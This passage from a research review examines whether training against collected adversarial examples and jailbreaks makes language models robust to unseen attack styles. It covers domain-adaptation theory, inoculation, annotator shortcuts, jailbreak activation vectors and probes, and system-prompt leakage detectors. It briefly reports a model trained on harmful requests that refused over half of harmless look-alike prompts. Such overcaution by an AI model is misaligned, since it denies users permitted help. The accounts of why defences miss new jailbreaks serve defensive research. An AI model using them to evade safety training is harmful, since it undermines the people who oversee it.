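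### Three explanations and their predictions

The table adds a third explanation, partial coverage, in which the model learns from training to handle some of the phenomena that matter for the task, such as counting or negation, but not others.

| Explanation | Ordinary hard inputs | Unseen attack styles | Harmless inputs that look like attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General competence | Fewer failures | Fewer failures on nearly all styles | No more false alarms |
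| Partial coverage | Fewer failures where the input involves a covered phenomenon | Fewer failures on styles that use covered phenomena | Little change |
| Resistance to the collected attacks | Little or no change | Fewer failures only where the same tricks or wording recur | Perhaps more false alarms |

Training on Adversarial NLI improved RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning but not on negation, which fits the partial coverage explanation. The model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, which fits the resistance explanation. dmz's suspicion that Redwood's classifier had learned telltale signs of the contractors' writing also fits the resistance explanation. More than one explanation can be true of the same model, because training can teach a skill and a shortcut at the same time.

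A simple calculation shows how partial coverage can look like general improvement. Suppose a share w of the attacks in a new style uses phenomena that the training covered, and training cuts the failure rate on those attacks from f₀ to f₁. If the failure rate on the other attacks stays at g, then

total gain = [w f₀ + (1 − w) g] − [w f₁ + (1 − w) g] = w(f₀ − f₁).

If f₀ is 60% and f₁ is 20%, the gain is 40 points on a style that uses only covered phenomena, 12 points where w is 0.3, and zero where w is 0. A model that improved by 12 points on every kind of attack would have the same total gain as the model in the w = 0.3 case. Splitting the test by phenomenon would distinguish the two, because under partial coverage the gain should be 40 points on some attacks and zero on the rest.

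Attackers who can adapt also control w. Once they notice numerical tricks no longer work, they can switch to others, and the gain disappears even though the model is still good with numbers.

Training can also make a model worse at whatever the attackers left out, such as the "when" questions they avoided in the randomised experiment. Suppose the covered phenomena make up 10% of inputs (w = 0.1), and failures fall by 40 points on those inputs but rise by 5 points on the other 90%. The net improvement is 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5 points, so transfer would be slightly negative despite a large and real improvement on the covered phenomena.

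### Why theory does not guarantee transfer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do on data unlike its training data. The theorem covers tasks with two possible answers. Let S be the source of the training data, here human-written attacks, and T the target, here an unseen attack style. With probability at least 1 − δ,

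error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + 4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

The error on S is how often the classifier fails on new attacks of the kind it trained on. Training lowers this term directly.

The divergence, d, measures how different the two styles look to the family of classifiers in use, such as all those that one network design can produce. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some percentage of S and some percentage of T, and half of d is the largest difference between those percentages for any pair. Researchers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell the two styles apart. If it does so perfectly, half of d reaches its maximum of 100% and the limit becomes useless. That is probably the case for human-written jailbreaks and GCG's strings of meaningless text, which are easy to tell apart.

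The square-root term allows for the error in estimating d from m unlabelled examples of each style. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the family can fit. For a network with a VC dimension of one million and 10,000 examples of each style, this term alone is about 178, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem helps explain what transfer depends on, but its bound is too loose to predict the failure rate of a large neural network.

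The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If λ is 60%, a classifier that fails on 5% of S must fail on at least 55% of T, however it is trained. Wrong labels or a weak model design can raise λ. For example, BiDAF, the old reading model that lost more than half its score on ordinary questions after adversarial training, may have no version that could do well on both kinds of question.

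The proof compares the trained classifier with the one that achieves λ, which Ben-David and colleagues call the ideal joint hypothesis. On T, the trained classifier can be wrong only where the ideal one is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on T is at most d/2 higher than on S. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the corresponding error rates and d/2 gives every term in the bound except the allowance for estimation.

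A generally competent model would behave much like the ideal classifier on both styles. But a model that had learned only the attackers' habits could have an equally low error on S, and the theorem's limit would be the same for both models.

A guarantee that robustness transfers to new data requires more than the assumption that an input has the same correct label whoever wrote it. That assumption seems reasonable, since a contradiction is a contradiction whether a crowdworker or a program produced it. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without labelled examples from the target data, no learning method can guarantee success unless two further conditions hold. The training and target data must be similar, and some classifier in the family must do well on both.

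They also examined giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target. For some pairs of tasks that look identical from the available data, this greatly improves performance on one task and greatly harms it on the other. Transfer may still be common in practice, but a team can't establish it by showing that its training attacks resemble the new ones.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

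A model may fail a challenge set because its training data lacked something easy to learn or because its design makes the problem hard. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a way to tell these apart: train the model briefly on a few examples from the challenge set, then test it again on both the challenge set and ordinary data. If the model does well on both, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the ordinary score falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because different cues predict their labels.

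The inoculation experiments used two NLI models and two reading comprehension models, all older than BERT. The gap in the table is the difference, before inoculation, between a model's score on ordinary data and its score on the challenge set.

| Challenge set | Effect on the gap | Effect on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and negation | Almost closed | Little change |
| Spelling errors and length | Little change | Little change |
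| Numerical reasoning | Closed | Substantial loss |
| AddSent (distracting sentences) | About 60% closed | Loss, of 7% for BiDAF |

One of the NLI models closed more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation with only 100 examples. Nie and colleagues' adversarial dataset, though far larger, had barely improved RoBERTa on either test. RoBERTa is a stronger model and could presumably learn to ignore "and true is true" just as easily, so the robustness probably didn't transfer because the attackers hadn't written examples like these, rather than because the model couldn't learn from them.

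A model that succeeds quickly after inoculation may also have learned a shortcut rather than a new skill. An NLI model is very unlikely to have learned algebra from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that a program with three simple rules could score above 80% on the numerical test. In 35% of the test's examples, the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". A model can therefore get a third of the test right by learning that one association. The antonym test has an even simpler flaw, because every correct answer is "contradiction".

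These flaws also affect the evidence on Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa's gain of 4 to 5 points on antonyms could come from answering "contradiction" more often. On the numerical test, RoBERTa reached 80.6%, about the same as the three-rule program, so the score does not prove that the model could calculate.

Inoculation can also lower newer models' scores on ordinary tests. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes RoBERTa models that decide whether a statement follows from a table. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved their performance on other altered examples but reduced it on the original tests.

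### Tests on writers absent from training

Testing on new writers can show whether a model has learned individual writers' habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested BERT this way on three datasets that people had written without trying to fool a model. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 84 people had written 5,457 examples. Accuracy on five groups of new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, but accuracy fell for all five. In MNLI, where 380 people had written more than 400,000 examples, accuracy on new writers ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

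A new writer's questions may simply be harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. This should have made little difference if the questions were just hard, but accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. It barely changed on MNLI. BERT could also identify the most productive CommonsenseQA writers from their questions alone.

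*Learning from the Worst* used few writers, which may help explain why its hate-speech classifiers' performance dropped more on new writers than RoBERTa's did in Adversarial NLI.

A perfect score on attacks from new writers would rule out dependence on one person's phrasing, but it would not prove general competence. The model could still depend on tricks that all the writers share.

### Models that see only part of the input

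Nie and colleagues used statement-only models to test whether the attackers' wording contains clues to the label. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI and reading datasets, groups such tests with others that hide, drop or shuffle words. A score well above chance suggests that there are clues but doesn't identify them.

On third-round attacks, training on Adversarial NLI helped a RoBERTa model that saw only the statement about as much as it helped one that also saw the passage. Clues in the statement's wording could therefore account for the whole gain, although the training sets differed and a model that sees the passage need not rely on the same clues. Wallace and colleagues found fewer such clues in their adversarial data than in their standard data, so adversarial collection does not always create them.

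Schlegel and colleagues warn that a score near chance does not prove a dataset free of clues, because a clue may depend on both parts of the input. A statement-only test would miss word overlap between the statement and the passage, for example, because the model is not given the passage. Word overlap is one of the best-known shortcuts in MNLI, so a model could pass this test and still fail on HANS.

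### Errors by phenomenon

Sorting errors by the skill each example requires is the most direct way to look for partial coverage. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours annotating all 3,200 development examples, recording a phenomenon only if a reader would need it to find the right label. An example can belong to several categories. A second expert annotated 200 of the examples and agreed with the linguist on 92% of decisions about broad categories, but only 75% about finer ones.

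| Category | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference, such as what a pronoun stands for | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky language, such as word order and wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning or facts from outside the text | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

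If a model learns to handle numbers from the first round, writers should have less success attacking it with numbers in later rounds. Williams and colleagues suggest this may explain the small decline in the second round. Nie and colleagues likewise think the shift towards other kinds of inference is compatible with adversarial training having improved the models.

But most of the decline came in the third round, when the passages also changed. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, and the share fell by 2.3 points between them. The third added fiction, news and other texts. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples, 17.2% of the news examples and 3.5% of the fiction examples.

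Williams and colleagues also report the average probability that models gave to the correct label. For a RoBERTa model trained on the first two rounds, this was 0.65 to 0.73 across the five categories on first-round examples, 0.41 to 0.50 on the second round, and 0.20 to 0.25 on the third. The probability thus varied much more by round than by category. Selection explains at least part of this, because the third-round writers had attacked that model, but broad categories such as "numbers" evidently do not capture what made an example difficult.

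The same problem affects their comparison of different kinds of text. The model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and 0.22 to 0.26 on every other kind of text. All the other kinds came from the third round, and the model did just as badly on that round as a whole, so the gap may not reflect a failure to transfer to new domains.

A model can also improve within a category without learning the skill. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, only 17% of the examples involving numbers were neutral, so a model could gain by answering "neutral" less often on such examples. This habit would lower its score on the numerical stress test, where statements with "more than" or "less than" are nearly always neutral. RoBERTa's gain of 18.5 points on that test is therefore unlikely to come from a label habit learned from Adversarial NLI. This makes a real but limited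 improvement with numbers more plausible, even though a three-rule program could match the final score.

### Do jailbreaks share an internal mechanism?

If several jailbreak styles exploit the same weakness in a language model, training against one might block the others. Researchers can look for such a weakness in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) did this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* and found evidence of a common mechanism. They compared a model's activations on harmful requests with and without a given jailbreak, then averaged the differences over 282 requests to get a "jailbreak vector" for that style. They then subtracted the vector from the activations while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked, most of them in other styles.

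On four models that are easy to jailbreak, each vector left at most 14% of the jailbreaks working on average. A random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working. On the three models where the researchers used the vector for GCG, it stopped every jailbreak tested, including those in human-written styles.

The shared mechanism seems to involve making a request look less harmful to the model. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from each vector, the share of jailbreaks still working on Vicuna 13B rose from 2% to 48%. On MPT 7B, it rose only from 5% to 7%, so there must be other shared components.

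The intervention also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 5 points on most models and by 16 points on Qwen 14B, where the vectors had stopped almost every jailbreak. MMLU does not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, so the results do not rule out that the vectors make models more likely to refuse requests in general.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were at least about 70% to 80% accurate on methods they had trained on. When the researchers left one of the ten most successful methods out of training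 and tested on it, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model without safety training.

Poor transfer between probes does not establish this. Some methods succeeded far more often than others. On the Mistral model, for example, the best method worked more than 90% of the time and the median one 26%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well by recognising the method. That would not help it with an unseen method, even if all methods exploited the same weakness.

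The two results are compatible if jailbreaks affect the model differently at first but share a later step. Subtracting a vector might restore refusal at that later step, while a probe trained on a few methods learns the earlier differences between them. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue for explaining each jailbreak separately. They restored refusal by replacing small parts of the model's activations on a jailbreak with those from the plain request, making only about six replacements on average. They also cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can succeed even when the model has recognised the request as harmful. Training a model to recognise harm better would do little against such attacks.

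A defence that acts on a late step shared by different attacks should therefore transfer better than a detector that learns what known attacks look like. This could explain why the defence in *AttentionSwitch* generalised well while Piet and colleagues' detector missed most automated jailbreaks. But working inside the model does not guarantee transfer. According to *Steering Beyond the Support*, existing defences that adjust activations depend on a fixed set of training attacks and fail on unseen ones. The paper proposes simulating the activations of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak.

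Clear internal differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts can also be misleading. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can reliably separate the two using activations in several model families, but such a classifier may be detecting the topic of the request rather than the attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public collection of attacks in which all the prompts of one family contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the text added to it. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests and also tested each request without the added text, which helps to distinguish recognizing the attack from recognizing the request.

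Transfer can be nearly perfect when the attacks all have the same goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. When the researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. In the mixture example, this may correspond to a w close to 1, because every attack has to be a request for the same thing. The lack of false alarms would be strong evidence against a shortcut only if the harmless prompts included ordinary questions about a chatbot's instructions.

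### Attacks that work on several models

Researchers also use "transfer" for an attack on one model that works on another, which is different from the transfer of robustness between attack styles. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied the transfer of attacks using 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 models. Strong jailbreaks were more likely to work on a second model if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made jailbreaks written for the imitator work better on the original.

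Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a basic flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. That would explain why the same attack works on several models, but it doesn't mean that training on the attack repairs the flaw. The model could learn to refuse that attack and remain vulnerable to others that exploit the same flaw, as KataGo remained vulnerable to new versions of the cyclic attack after training against it.
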